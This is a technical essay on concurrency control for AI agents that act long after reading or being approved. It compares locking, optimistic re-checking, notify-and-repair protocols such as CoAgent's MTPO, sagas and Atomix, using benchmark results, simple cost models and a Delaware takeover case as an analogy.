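In ATCC, if two transactions request the same lock, the one with higher priority can take it and make the other restart. A transaction's priority rises with its number of queries, time spent waiting for locks, number of restarts and estimated reasoning time, so an agent that has done a lot of work is less likely to lose that work. But changing priorities can create a deadlock, because a transaction may start waiting when its priority is low, then gain priority and block the transaction it is waiting for. ATCC therefore tests a waiting transaction's requests again whenever its priority rises.

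The tests used three workloads. The first was YCSB, a benchmark of simple reads and writes, run on a table of a million rows with ten operations per transaction. The second was TPC-C, which simulates a wholesaler, using only its new-order and payment transactions. The third was flight booking with a ChatGPT model. In the standard mix, 80% of the clients behaved like agents and the rest ran short, ordinary transactions.

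Zhou and colleagues compared ATCC with six other methods. Wound-Wait uses locks and favours older transactions, as Spanner does. Silo and Polaris are optimistic methods, and Polaris adds priorities. MOCC and Plor combine locks with checks, while Polyjuice learns a policy for transactions known in advance. The flight-booking test included only Wound-Wait and Silo, because the other four did not support standard SQL, which the agent used for its queries.

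The table shows how many agent transactions ATCC completed in a given time, relative to the alternatives. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes, and users usually pay for them.

| Workload | Completed agent transactions | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| YCSB, few conflicts | ATCC, Silo and most others close together; Polyjuice worst | ATCC about 3% behind Silo in overall speed |
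| YCSB, moderate conflicts | 18.1 times Polaris, 76.9 times Polyjuice | About 16% fewer tokens than Plor |
| YCSB, many conflicts | 2.2 times Wound-Wait, 3.1 times MOCC; the rest near zero | About 35,000 tokens per transaction, against over 500,000 for Silo and Polaris |
| TPC-C, 100 warehouses | All methods scaled almost in proportion to the number of workers | Few conflicts |
| TPC-C, 1 warehouse | 2.2 times Wound-Wait, over 10 times the rest | Many conflicts |
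| Flight booking | 2 times Wound-Wait, 2.5 times Silo | About 13,000 tokens, against 33,000 for Silo |

In the flight-booking test, ATCC completed about 2.5 agent transactions a second. All but the slowest 0.01% of transactions finished within about 70 seconds, compared with 290 seconds for Wound-Wait. Total throughput, including ordinary transactions, was about 5,000 transactions a second, similar to Silo's and nearly ten times Wound-Wait's. In another YCSB test, which varied the share of agents from none to all, ATCC aborted only about 0.2% of transactions throughout, while Silo's token use peaked at about 100,000 per agent transaction.

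*ATCC* reports an improvement of "up to four orders of magnitude", or 10,000 times, in its summary, but the largest ratio in its discussion of the results is 76.9. Such a ratio can be arbitrarily large when the competing system completes almost nothing. The flight-booking result is smaller but more convincing, because a language model did the reasoning in that test.

The YCSB and TPC-C tests simulated an agent's thinking with random pauses of 1 to 20 milliseconds. Ten pauses add up to about a tenth of a second, compared with the real agent's 20 seconds. The token figures are also estimates. Zhou and colleagues multiplied 2,703 tokens by the number of operations, then added the same amount again for each restart, so the token savings largely reflect fewer restarts. A YCSB transaction without a restart counts as about 27,000 tokens, and a total of 500,000 means more than 17 restarts.

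ATCC holds every lock until the transaction ends, since releasing one sooner would expose the agent's earlier reads to changes again. This may be acceptable for a minute, but if an agent waited 16 hours for a manager, the locks would last overnight, assuming the database allowed the transaction to stay open that long. ATCC would also count the wait as reasoning time, which would give the agent a very high priority when it resumed, even though it had only been waiting.

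### Notifying an agent and letting it repair its work

When an agent's information changes, ATCC makes it start again. *CoAgent* proposes telling the agent what has changed and letting it correct only the affected part of its work. Its protocol is called Monotonic Trajectory Pre-Order (MTPO).

Suppose two agents work on the same Kubernetes cluster. One has to repair every service that runs a faulty version of a program, including one called geo. The other has to make a trial copy of geo. The repair agent lists the services before the copy exists, and the copying agent reads geo's version before the repair. Both agents finish their tasks, but the trial copy contains the faulty version. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would not have contained it.

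MTPO gives each agent a rank at launch and aims for the result they would have produced one after another in that order. If the repair agent ranks first, the work goes like this:

1. Both agents start at once, without locks.
2. Each agent's reads include its own changes and those of agents ranked before it, but leave out changes by agents ranked after it. If the trial copy already exists when the repair agent lists the services, the list omits it. This is a filtered read.
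3. The copying agent reads geo's faulty version and makes the copy.
4. The repair agent corrects geo. CoAgent's software sends the copying agent a notice with the new version.
5. The copying agent works out that only the version in its copy is wrong, and corrects that. It keeps the rest of its work.

Notices travel only from earlier-ranked agents to later ones, because otherwise two agents could keep correcting each other forever. Suppose x and y both start at 8, the first agent has to set x to half of y, and the second has to set y to half of x. The first sets x to 4, so the second sets y to 2. If the first then received a notice, it would change x to 1, and so on. With one-way notices, x stays at 4 and y at 2, the same result as running the first agent and then the second.

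To provide filtered reads, CoAgent can keep old copies of files or record the output of a command after every change. When a database query has to run on the live data, CoAgent temporarily undoes the later-ranked agents' changes, runs the query and tells those agents, which then decide whether to redo their changes.

Changes can also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose a price is 100 pounds, the first-ranked agent has to add 10 and the second has to double it. The correct result is 220. If the doubling comes first, the price is already 200 when the first agent adds its 10. CoAgent undoes the doubling, adds 10 to the original price and doubles the result, without needing the agents to judge anything. If the second agent had instead set the price to 150, CoAgent would record the late addition and leave the price at 150.

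Every change takes effect immediately, so people and programs outside CoAgent can act on a value before CoAgent corrects it. For example, customers may already have bought the goods for 200 pounds.

Tools must prepare for their changes to be undone, for example by saving a database's contents before deleting it. Developers must also declare what each tool reads and changes. General commands typed into the command line don't come with these declarations, so CoAgent uses a separate agent to turn them into suitable tools. That agent is allowed to inspect the system but not change it.

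CoAgent blocks irreversible actions, such as sending an email or a payment, until every earlier-ranked agent has committed. This works like a lock on those actions alone, but it can still cause long waits. A refund agent ranked tenth cannot pay until the first nine have committed, even if they are all changing product descriptions.

MTPO's proof assumes that each agent would do its task correctly if it ran alone, makes every change through a registered tool, and judges each notice correctly. Databases do not normally rely on anything like the last assumption, and in CoAgent's own tests the agents misjudged a notice in five of 100 trials. When an agent wrongly dismisses a notice, it leaves a bad result without an error message.

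### Acting now and compensating later

CoAgent's undo step comes from sagas, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987 for transactions that would otherwise hold their locks too long. A saga divides the work into steps, each a short transaction, and pairs each step with a compensation, an action that reverses its effect, such as a refund after a charge. Each step commits and releases its locks as soon as it finishes. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order.

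Suppose a travel agency is arranging a weekend around a concert:

1. It books a hotel room that it can cancel free of charge.
2. It books a flight that it can cancel for 10 pounds.
3. It buys a concert ticket for 90 pounds that nobody will refund.

If the concert has sold out by the third step, the agency cancels the flight and then the room, and loses 10 pounds. If it had bought the ticket first and then found no flight, it would have lost 90 pounds. The agency should therefore take the irreversible action last, and re-check the approval and the other bookings immediately before it.

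Only one action can be last, though. If the flight is also non-refundable, the agency can't rely on compensation, so it needs the airline or the ticket seller to reserve a place while it buys from the other.

A saga doesn't isolate its unfinished work from everyone else. While the agency holds the hotel's last room, the hotel turns another guest away, and cancelling the booking later won't bring that guest back. Compensation can also fail, for example if a customer has already spent a duplicate refund.

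A compensation can rely on outdated facts too. For example, a colleague may refund a charge before the saga does, so the saga's refund should be a conditional write. The program that runs the saga must also record which steps it has finished so that it can resume after a crash without repeating them.

### Company takeovers

Gray (1981) traces the idea of a database transaction to contract law, where parties who distrust each other may appoint an escrow officer to coordinate a deal. When a company is sold, the buyer and seller often sign the contract months before the sale closes, perhaps because a regulator has to approve it or the buyer has to arrange a loan. The business keeps operating in the meantime, and its value can change.

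A typical contract combines locking and re-checking:

1. At signing, the seller makes statements about the business, and the parties agree on a price.
2. Until closing, clauses called covenants restrict what the seller may do without the buyer's consent. The seller may have to run the business in the ordinary way and avoid selling important assets.
3. At closing, the parties test whether the seller's statements are still accurate and whether it has kept the covenants. They often also test for a "material adverse effect", broadly a serious and lasting decline in the business. If a required condition has failed, the buyer can refuse to complete the purchase.

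The covenants work as a lock, but they bind only the people who signed the contract. The tests at closing can catch changes that nobody could forbid. Contracts usually allow small changes at this stage, much as a corrected name should not block a refund.

*AB Stable VIII LLC v. MAPS Hotels and Resorts One LLC*, a case in the US state of Delaware, tested both parts. In September 2019, AB Stable agreed to sell for $5.8 billion a company that owned 15 luxury hotels. The parties expected to complete the sale in April 2020. By then, Covid-19 had emptied the hotels. The seller had closed two of them, sharply reduced services at the others and laid off or furloughed thousands of employees. The buyer refused to complete the purchase, and the seller sued.

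In November 2020, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that the pandemic was not a material adverse effect under this contract, because the definition excluded calamities. The buyer had therefore accepted the risk that something like a pandemic would reduce the hotels' value. But the seller had also promised to run the business only in the ordinary course, "consistent with past practice". The court found that the seller's response to the pandemic broke this promise, so the buyer could withdraw and recover its deposit. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed this in December 2021.

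The seller had argued that its measures were reasonable and that other hotels were doing the same. The argument failed because the covenant required the hotels to be compared with their own past and had no exception for reasonable responses to an emergency. A lock like this can forbid a sensible response to a change that the lock could not have prevented.

The contract let the seller ask the buyer for permission to depart from normal practice, and the buyer could not unreasonably refuse. The seller asked only after making major changes.

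## How the costs grow with the length of the gap

The gap between approval and execution can range from a few milliseconds for a database lock to months for the covenants in a company takeover. Locking and re-checking both cost more as the gap grows, but the costs rise at different rates. A simplified model, devised for this comparison and not a published result, shows where the costs diverge. Its formulas for repeated work are standard.

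### One agent, one record

Suppose an agent's approved action depends on one record, which other people want to change at random moments, λ times an hour on average. Any change invalidates the action. The gap lasts T hours. A lock makes the other people wait until the gap is over, while a re-check lets them go ahead and has the agent start again if the record has changed.

An attempt survives if no change arrives during the gap. The probability of this is e<sup>−λT</sup>, where λ is the average number of changes per hour and T is the length of the gap in hours. With one change every ten hours on average (λ = 0.1), an attempt survives a 1-hour gap 90% of the time, a 10-hour gap 37% of the time and a 30-hour gap 5% of the time.

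If the agent checks only at the end, every attempt takes the full T hours. The agent needs e<sup>λT</sup> attempts on average, so the expected total time is T × e<sup>λT</sup>. *Energy-aware checkpointing of divisible tasks with soft or hard deadlines* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) derives an equivalent formula for computing jobs whose errors are detected only in a final check.

If the agent learns of a change at once, it can abandon the attempt immediately. It still fails e<sup>λT</sup> − 1 times on average, but each failure now corresponds to exactly one change. Changes arrive λ times an hour, so the expected total time is (e<sup>λT</sup> − 1) ÷ λ. *Sequencing, task failures, and capacity* (Zhu, Paul and Aytug, 2025) gives this formula for machines that break down mid-job, such as a machine tool that cuts titanium aircraft parts and has to begin a new part after every breakdown.

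Under a lock, the agent finishes in T hours. On average, other people try to make λT changes in that time and wait T/2 hours for each, so they wait λT²/2 hours in total.

| Gap | Agent's total time, checking at the end | Agent's total time, told at once | Other people's waiting under a lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 hours | 1.05 hours | 0.05 hours |
| 10 hours | 27 hours | 17 hours | 5 hours |
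| 30 hours | 603 hours | 191 hours | 45 hours |

An agent that checks only at the end of a 30-hour gap would need about 25 days to get one action through.

### Whose hour costs more

The agent's totals include the T hours it needs anyway. Excluding those, a one-hour gap adds 0.1 hours for the agent if it checks at the end and 0.05 hours if it learns of changes immediately, while a lock takes 0.05 hours of other people's time. For short gaps, these three losses are roughly λT², λT²/2 and λT²/2. Doubling the gap doubles both the number of changes and the time lost to each, so all three losses quadruple. As long as λT stays small, the length of the gap therefore doesn't favor either remedy, and the choice depends on how much each party's time is worth.

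For long gaps, the cost of redoing the work grows exponentially, so the agent's time has to be much cheaper for re-checking to be worthwhile. The next table gives the break-even price of an agent's hour as a share of the hourly cost of the people who would otherwise wait.

| Gap | Re-checking at the end is cheaper below | Re-checking with immediate notice is cheaper below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 48% | 97% |
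| 10 hours | 29% | 70% |
| 30 hours | 8% | 28% |

Estimates of what an agent's hour costs differ widely. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a 2025 chart from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. At their most economical, the models on the chart cost between 40 cents and 40 dollars an hour, against 120 dollars for a human software engineer. Near the limit of its abilities, one model cost 350 dollars an hour. Ord warned that the prices for some of the most expensive models were only estimates. *AI's capability improvements*, a later analysis of METR's data, puts the cost at roughly 3% of a person's for tasks that a model completes about half the time. It argues that Ord's method overstated the typical cost by a factor of 9 to 64, because it divides the budget for a model's longest tasks by the length of shorter ones.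 Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast, so all these figures date quickly.

All these figures count an "hour" as work that would take a person an hour, so they fit the model only if the agent works at a person's pace. On that assumption, an agent that costs 3% as much as a person should re-check for gaps of up to about 43 hours, even if it checks only at the end. If the agent costs 350 dollars an hour and a person costs 120, locking is cheaper for every gap.

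An agent waiting for a manager, on the other hand, uses almost no computing. If it works for ten minutes and then waits 16 hours for approval, checking at the end leads to about five attempts. The language model's 50 minutes of work may cost very little, but the customer waits 79 hours and the manager has to approve the same refund five times. With a lock, the rest of the staff would wait about 13 hours in total. The low price of computing doesn't decide between the two methods, because most of the burden falls on people either way.

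### Fewer restarts, or smaller ones

In the figures so far, every change sends the agent back to the start, as it would under a version check. If only one change in five breaks a safety condition, checking the conditions instead cuts λ from 0.1 to 0.02. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson Processes* explains that if each random arrival has the same independent chance of counting, the ones that count still arrive at random, but less often. The 10-hour gap then takes 12 hours in total, down from 27, and the 30-hour gap takes 55, down from 603.

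A lock that stopped only the harmful changes would also help, cutting other people's waiting from 5 hours to 1 for the 10-hour gap. But it would cut waiting to a fifth whatever the length of the gap, whereas the gain from a better re-check keeps growing as the gap gets longer. Real changes may not be so independent, since a finance department that reviews its limits may make several harmful changes in one afternoon.

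Checking more often also helps. An agent that checks every hour gets through the 10-hour gap in 18 hours, nearly as fast as if it were notified of each change immediately. Since a database can test conditions in a fraction of a millisecond, there is seldom a good reason to check only at the end.

The agent could also save finished stages, so that it restarts only the current one. In the formula from Zhu and colleagues, the expected times of separate stages add up. Three 10-hour stages would take 52 hours on average with immediate notice, compared with 191 for a single 30-hour attempt. The real saving would be smaller, because a refund limit can still change after the agent has completed the stage that read it.

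Locking on the second attempt limits the agent's time. With a 10-hour gap, the agent would take 16 hours on average and other people would wait about 3, compared with 10 and 5 with a lock from the start. With a 30-hour gap, the first attempt fails so often that making it achieves little. The agent would take 59 hours, and other people would still wait 43, compared with 45 with a lock from the start.

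### Urgent changes, queues and uneven timing

In the model, an hour's delay to a spelling correction counts the same as an hour's delay to blocking a stolen card, but some changes must not wait. If urgent changes can override the lock, the agent also has to re-check the approved conditions at execution.

The model also assumes that the people who wait need the record only for a moment. If they are instead agents that each need a lock for T hours, a queue builds up. At λ = 0.1, the standard formula for such queues gives an average wait of 2.5 hours when each lock lasts 5 hours, and about 40 hours when each lasts 9. At 10 hours, agents request locks as fast as earlier ones are released, and the queue grows without limit. The formula λT²/2 therefore applies only when one slow agent works among quick colleagues.

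Changes seldom arrive at a steady rate. Zhu and colleagues study how to order jobs when the rate varies. Suppose an agent has an eight-hour job and a two-hour job, and starts at night, when nobody will change anything for the first eight hours. After that, changes arrive at the usual rate of 0.1 an hour. If the agent hears of changes at once, it finishes both jobs in an average of 10.2 hours if it does the long one first, and 12.0 hours if it does the short one first.

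Gaps also vary in length, and a few very long ones can account for most of the average. *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (2007) shows that the expected total time can be infinite. If gaps follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 9 hours, and a restarted job takes as long as before, the expected total is 90 hours, compared with 15 for a fixed gap of 9 hours. With a mean of 10 hours, it is infinite. This is a good reason to limit the number of retries. This reason applies less to approvals, because a manager who took all night the first time may answer in a minute the second time.

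### Tasks that touch many records

An agent that locks several records can also deadlock with another. In 1996, Gray, Helland and colleagues, in *The Dangers of Replication and a Solution*, estimated how often this happens. Imagine *k* transactions running at once, each of which locks *n* records, one after another, out of *D* in the database:

1. The other transactions are about halfway through on average, so they hold about *kn*/2 locks.
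2. Each new request therefore has a chance of *kn*/2*D* of meeting a lock.
3. A transaction makes *n* requests, so its chance of having to wait is about *kn*²/2*D*.
4. For a deadlock, the transaction it waits for must also be waiting for it. The chance of that is about the square of the chance of waiting, divided by *k*, or *kn*⁴/4*D*².

Larger transactions also take longer, so more of them overlap. If *r* transactions start every second and each spends *a* seconds per record, then *k* = *r* × *n* × *a*, and the chance that a transaction deadlocks is about

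*r* × *a* × *n*⁵ ÷ 4*D*².

Locking ten times as many records makes a deadlock 100,000 times as likely. Suppose one agent starts every minute, in a database of a million records, and spends six seconds on each record it locks. If each agent locks 10 records, about one in 400 million agents will deadlock. If each locks 100, one in 4,000 will deadlock and one in 20 will have to wait for a lock.

The gap affects the chance of deadlock through *a*. An agent that spends six seconds on each record is 1,000 times as likely to deadlock as a program that spends six milliseconds, if both start equally often and lock the same number of records. A company can weaken the effect by limiting how many agents run at once. With *k* fixed, the chance of deadlock rises only with the fourth power of *n*, as in the University of Washington lecture slide *Mathematical Model of Locking*. Locking ten times as many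 records still makes deadlock 10,000 times as likely.

The formula assumes that all records are used equally often, and it ignores reads. In real systems, some records are used far more than others, such as a shared refund limit, and this makes deadlocks more likely. Agents mostly read, which makes deadlocks less likely because shared locks do not conflict with one another. But agents also read broadly, so it is safer to lock only the few records that the safety conditions need than everything the agent read.

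Gray and colleagues also considered computers that work offline and exchange their changes later. A computer's chance of a conflict when it reconnects grows with the square of its time offline, because both its own changes and everyone else's accumulate. Suppose ten salespeople each change 20 of a million records a day on their laptops. A laptop that reconnects every evening has a 0.4% chance of a conflict each time, while one that reconnects after five working days has a 10% chance. Gray and colleagues proposed running each offline transaction again on the main database and accepting it if it passes a test, such as "the price is no higher than the one quoted". They thought that rejecting every transaction whose result had changed would probably be too pessimistic, which is also a problem with version checks.

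### Why the early studies disagreed

By the mid-1980s, researchers had compared locking and restarting many times and got contradictory answers. *Concurrency Control Performance Modeling* (Agrawal, Carey and Livny, 1987) reproduced the conflicting results in a single simulation, mainly by varying the amount of hardware.

One study compared two-phase locking, Kung and Robinson's optimistic method, and a method that takes locks but restarts a transaction whenever it runs into another transaction's lock. Hardware was added in units of one processor and two disks. With 1, 5 or 10 units, two-phase locking had the highest peak throughput. With 25, the optimistic method's peak was slightly higher.

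At that point, the disks spent 30% of the time on useful work under either method. They were busy for 34% of the time in total under locking and 81% under the optimistic method, so well over half of the optimistic method's disk work went into transactions that later had to restart. This did not reduce throughput because the disks would otherwise have been idle. Many of the studies that favoured restarts had assumed unlimited hardware, where wasted work never slows other transactions.

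Agrawal and colleagues also tested gaps directly. Simulated users read some records, thought for a while and then made their changes, on a system with a single hardware unit. Each transaction needed about half a second of computing. Locking did better when users thought for 1 second, but the optimistic method did better when they thought for 5 or 10 seconds. During the long pauses, locks kept other users waiting while the hardware was mostly idle, which left plenty of capacity for restarts.

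Some earlier studies replaced each restarted transaction with a new one that used different records. This made repeated conflicts rarer and made the methods that restart most look better than they should, though it did not change which method came first. The assumption that a restarted transaction uses different records may be more accurate for agents than it was for databases, since the flight-booking agent in ATCC's tests often looked at different flights on its next run.

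### When thinking is the expensive part

If model computing is limited, or the company pays for each token, then computing is the scarce resource and the 1987 results favour locking for an agent. An agent also reads, thinks and then writes, and its thinking takes far longer than the database's work, a pattern for which the 1987 simulation favoured re-checking. But the thinking in that simulation used no hardware, because it represented a person looking at a screen. When a language model does the thinking, every restart repeats the computation. A company with computing capacity that would otherwise stand idle overnight is closer to the case that favours re-checking, and can allow more retries.

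*Position* (2026), a paper on multi-agent systems, concludes that neither remedy fits well, because locks block other agents for too long and restarts waste expensive computing. It suggests protocols that can interrupt an agent during its reasoning or return it to an earlier point in its work. Either would move the agent from the first column of the model's results towards the second, or let it repeat only part of the task.

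*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* recommends locking when wasting a run of the model is worse than losing the collaboration that the lock prevents. In its prototype, however, the model ran even when the agent could not get the lock, so the lock saved no computing. To save it, a program has to request the lock before it calls the model.

If each attempt at an action costs 50 pence in computing and half of all attempts fail, the agent needs two attempts on average, so re-checking adds 50 pence per action. That equals the cost of one minute of a colleague's time at 30 pounds an hour. A lock is therefore cheaper than re-checking if it makes colleagues wait less than a minute per action on average.

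## What happened when agents used locks and re-checks

How long a lock makes colleagues wait depends on how soon an agent acts on what it has read. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports turn lengths for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by its user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The length that one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January.

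The difference between seconds and minutes matters more when an agent reads many records. If an agent relies on 20 records, each of which changes once every ten hours on average, the chance that at least one changes is about 2.5% in 45 seconds and 78% in 45 minutes.

Some jobs last much longer than a single turn. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed one night in which agents built 11 features for a phone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours, or about 80 minutes each. For each feature, a managing agent approved a plan, another agent wrote and tested the code, and the managing agent merged the result after two reviews. The model was working for only 26% of the night. The rest included tests, builds and idle time, so even an infinitely fast model would have taken about 59 minutes per feature.

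Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely across many sessions. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, an article from November 2026, covers tasks that take days or weeks. Software can save an agent's progress on these tasks so it can resume after a crash, but the article lists changes that happen while the agent waits as one of the remaining problems.

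These run lengths differ from the "time horizons" in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which measure how long human experts need for tasks that a model completes in about half of its attempts. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, and METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

There seem to be no published measurements of how long people take to approve an agent's actions, so the 16-hour wait in the refund example is an illustration, not a typical figure. Claude Code asks before each action by default, but Anthropic found that new users let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. When the agent stopped on its own, it was seeking approval or confirmation 11% of the time.

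### How agents differ from database transactions

*CoAgent* says that database methods suit agents badly, partly because agents think for a long time between reading and writing, read broadly and are expensive to restart. Optimistic control also requires private copies, but the live systems agents work on often cannot be copied. For example, an agent repairing a running cluster of servers has to change the real cluster to find out whether the repair works. Two-phase locking has a similar problem after a deadlock, because the agent that has to give way may already have changed the cluster.

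The model also keeps using the information in its context, the text it works from, until the agent rereads a record or receives notice of a change.

Many developers avoid these problems by running agents one at a time, which is slower than running them in parallel. Others give each agent its own files to change, but an agent can still rely on a file that another is changing. A third approach is to give each agent a copy of the whole project and merge the copies afterwards. This works to some extent for program code, but nobody can merge two copies of a live production system.

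### Ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict

*CoAgent* compared five ways of running two agents that need the same resources. Of the ten tasks, five came from WorkBench, a simulated office with email, calendars and customer records, and five from AIOpsLab, in which agents repair faults in a live Kubernetes cluster. Neither benchmark was meant for agents working together, so the researchers paired each task with a second one written to conflict with it. They counted a result as correct if it matched what the two agents could have produced by working one after the other, in either order.

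Every pair ran ten times under each method, for 100 trials per method. All the agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model. A trial counted as a failure if one agent had to restart five times in a row. Speeds and token use in the table are relative to running the agents one after the other.

| Method | Speed | Tokens | Correctness and conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 1 | 1 | The standard for comparison |
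| Both at once, uncoordinated | About 1.5 | About 1 | 13% correct |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | Substantially more | Far more correct than uncoordinated; 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 1.83 | Far more correct than uncoordinated; 0.95 aborts per trial |
| MTPO (notices and repairs) | 1.4 | 1.15 | About 5% less correct than one after the other |

Uncoordinated agents were less than twice as fast as agents working one at a time, because each pair took as long as its slower task. For example, if one task takes 20 seconds and the other 10, running them together cuts the total from 30 seconds to 20, which is 1.5 times as fast.

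Locking eliminated nearly all of that gain. Both agents began by reading widely, so their shared locks led to a deadlock when each needed to change something the other had read. Optimistic control avoided these deadlocks but was slower than running the agents one after the other, because nearly every trial included an abort and a restart.

The optimistic method that CoAgent tested compared read sets. ShiftGuard's tests suggest that checking safety conditions would avoid many needless restarts, but CoAgent did not test such a check. It also did not test locking only the few records that mattered.

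The conflict rate matters even more. If only one pair in ten conflicted and the others ran as fast as uncoordinated agents, optimistic control would be about 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn and would use about 8% more tokens. MTPO was equally fast when every pair conflicted.

### Five runs of the Kubernetes case

One of the ten pairs was the repair agent and the agent making a trial copy of the service geo. Engineers call such a copy a canary, because it later receives a little live traffic to show whether a new release works. The canary should end up with the repaired version of the program, and each method handled this differently:

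- **One after the other (50.2 seconds, correct).** The second agent sees everything the first has done.
- **Uncoordinated (31.8 seconds, wrong).** The copying agent reads the faulty version after 4.5 seconds and creates the canary after 6.1. The repair agent, which listed the services before the canary existed, starts fixing the others after 8.2 seconds.
- **Two-phase locking (53.1 seconds, correct).** The agents deadlock after about 16 seconds. The copying agent loses its work and restarts, but then has to wait for the repair agent to finish. It spends about 21 seconds waiting in total.
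- **Optimistic control (63.7 seconds, correct).** The copying agent has read the whole cluster, so the repairs make its final check fail. It discards about 32 seconds of work and begins again.
- **MTPO (32.8 seconds, correct).** The copying agent receives a notice and finishes correcting its canary 6.4 seconds after the repair agent fixes geo.

In the uncoordinated run, a re-check immediately before creating the canary would not have prevented the mistake. The repair came about two seconds later, so the copying agent would have found the same faulty version it had read before. A more capable model might not have done better either, since both agents were doing what they had been asked.

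The repair agent looked over the cluster again when it finished. It saw the new canary but decided the canary was outside the incident it had to fix. A program that tested the explicit condition "no service runs the faulty version" would have caught the mistake. Without that test, nobody would have noticed until the canary began to receive traffic.

### Why another study found lower costs

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* found that protection added much less overhead. Its main test ran 900 sessions with GPT-4o on three small tasks. In one, an editor and a reviewer worked on the same document. In another, a planner wrote a plan and an executor carried it out. In the third, called triage, a support ticket passed from a reporter to an agent that set its priority and then to an engineer.

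The study compared unprotected agents with agents that used either locking or snapshot isolation, in which each agent works from a fixed view of the data and the system checks for conflicts when the agent commits its changes. Locking raised the cost of triage to 1.6 times the unprotected cost, and to about 2.3 times in a repeat test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It added almost no cost on the other two tasks. Snapshot isolation added no measurable cost on any of the three.

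Part of the explanation is that these systems dropped conflicting operations that CoAgent's would have retried. In the editing task, both methods dropped the reviewer's change in every session. Each session cost about as much as an unprotected one but left the review unfinished, and a fair estimate of the cost of protection has to include the cost of finishing the work.

A later comparison found that snapshot isolation used about 8% more tokens on the planning task. The test had only 30 sessions for each method and task, and a program aborted commits at random with a preset probability of 5%. The 8% is therefore a rough estimate of the extra tokens used at that abort rate, and the test didn't measure how often agents really conflict.

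The study's most useful cost measurement comes from 155 pairs of sessions in which agents did retry after real conflicts. The extra token use, as a percentage, was about

0.1 + 108 × the abort rate.

An abort rate of 5% therefore adds about 5.5%, while a rate of 80% adds about 86%. *CoAgent* counts aborts differently, but its 83% increase under heavy conflict seems unsurprising given these figures. Its agents also had more work to lose when they aborted. The GPT-4o sessions in the timing test lasted only 5 to 9 seconds, and an abort usually meant regenerating one response, not redoing a task with many steps.

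In the same 155 pairs, locking changed token use by no more than about 1%, but it slowed agents down because they had to take turns. The estimated delay grew several-fold with 16 agents. These results are consistent with the older database simulations, in which locks left hardware idle while restarts kept it busy with wasted work.

### Locking each call or the whole task

A developer might lock a record only during each tool call to avoid long waits. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents handling orders in a simulated shop. Some agents tried to cancel an order while others tried to change its delivery address. Each agent read the order, paused to plan, and then made its change. The table gives results for four agents with a simulated planning pause.

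| Method | Conflicts per run | Average wait on the same order | Average wait on different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.97 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Lock during each call | 4.91 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Lock for the whole task | 0 | 112 ms | 45 ms |
| Optimistic re-check | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Atomix | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |

Locking each call barely helped, because the agent released its lock on the order after reading it and left the order unprotected while planning. Two-phase locking forbids this early release. A lock for the whole task prevented the conflicts but made agents wait even when they were working on different orders. The pauses in this test were short, but in a related test with a real model, the lock blocked every other agent for the whole of each model call, about 700 milliseconds.

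The optimistic method avoided both conflicts and waiting by rejecting changes. When GPT-4o-mini did the planning, the method rejected three changes per run with four agents and seven with eight. Presumably it accepted one agent's change in each run and rejected the others.

Atomix, a combined design, records what each agent reads and changes, then makes a change final only when no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. If an agent's information is out of date, Atomix aborts the agent's work and retries it. The waiting times in the table count only time agents spent blocked, so they may leave out much of the time spent on these retries.

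Mohammadi and colleagues also made tool calls fail at random while the agents competed. When 10% of calls failed, 84% of runs finished cleanly with Atomix, 82% with optimistic re-checks, 81% with a lock for the whole task, and 67% without protection. When 30% failed, the figures were 65%, 62%, 62% and 17%, in the same order. The differences between the first three methods were not statistically significant. Locking and re-checking were about equally safe here, so the choice was between making agents wait and rejecting some of their work.

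Emails had to be handled separately because nobody can unsend them. In 500 trials where a confirmation email should not have gone out, a system that relied on compensation sent 400. Atomix held each email until the rest of the work was final and sent none. But when the researchers deliberately mislabelled email as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500.

### Reads that a monitor cannot see

Re-checking what an agent has read requires a record of those reads. Atomix relies on developers to declare what each tool reads and changes. If a declaration is too broad, agents wait or retry more than they need to. If it is too narrow, the system may miss a change that matters. When Mohammadi and colleagues tested this mistake, 66 of 200 conflicts got through.

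In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) tried to record automatically what each agent reads. Agents request shared information through a server, which logs the version it gives them. When an agent later submits a change, the server checks whether anything that agent read now has a newer version. Suppose one agent is writing a database migration while another changes the database's design. The server rejects the migration because it relies on the old design, and the first agent has to read the new one and try again.

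In one test, four agents wrote plans for data systems that depended on one another. With the check turned off, 590 of 639 changes relied on outdated information. With it turned on, the server accepted none of the 638 changes while they were out of date.

The log does not capture everything an agent uses, because an agent can rely on something it read several steps earlier without requesting it again. Across 8,400 steps of programming work with GPT-4o-mini, 73.9% of the agents' references to shared records had no request in the same step. The share ranged from 51% to 84% across projects.

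Keeping the log for the whole session covered 99.8% of references, which solved most of this problem. But an agent can reference a record without using it. Khan asked agents to list the records behind each change, and a human reviewer judged that about half of the listed uses were not genuine. A session-long log is safer than a log of one step, but it can stop an agent because of something it read an hour ago and no longer needs.

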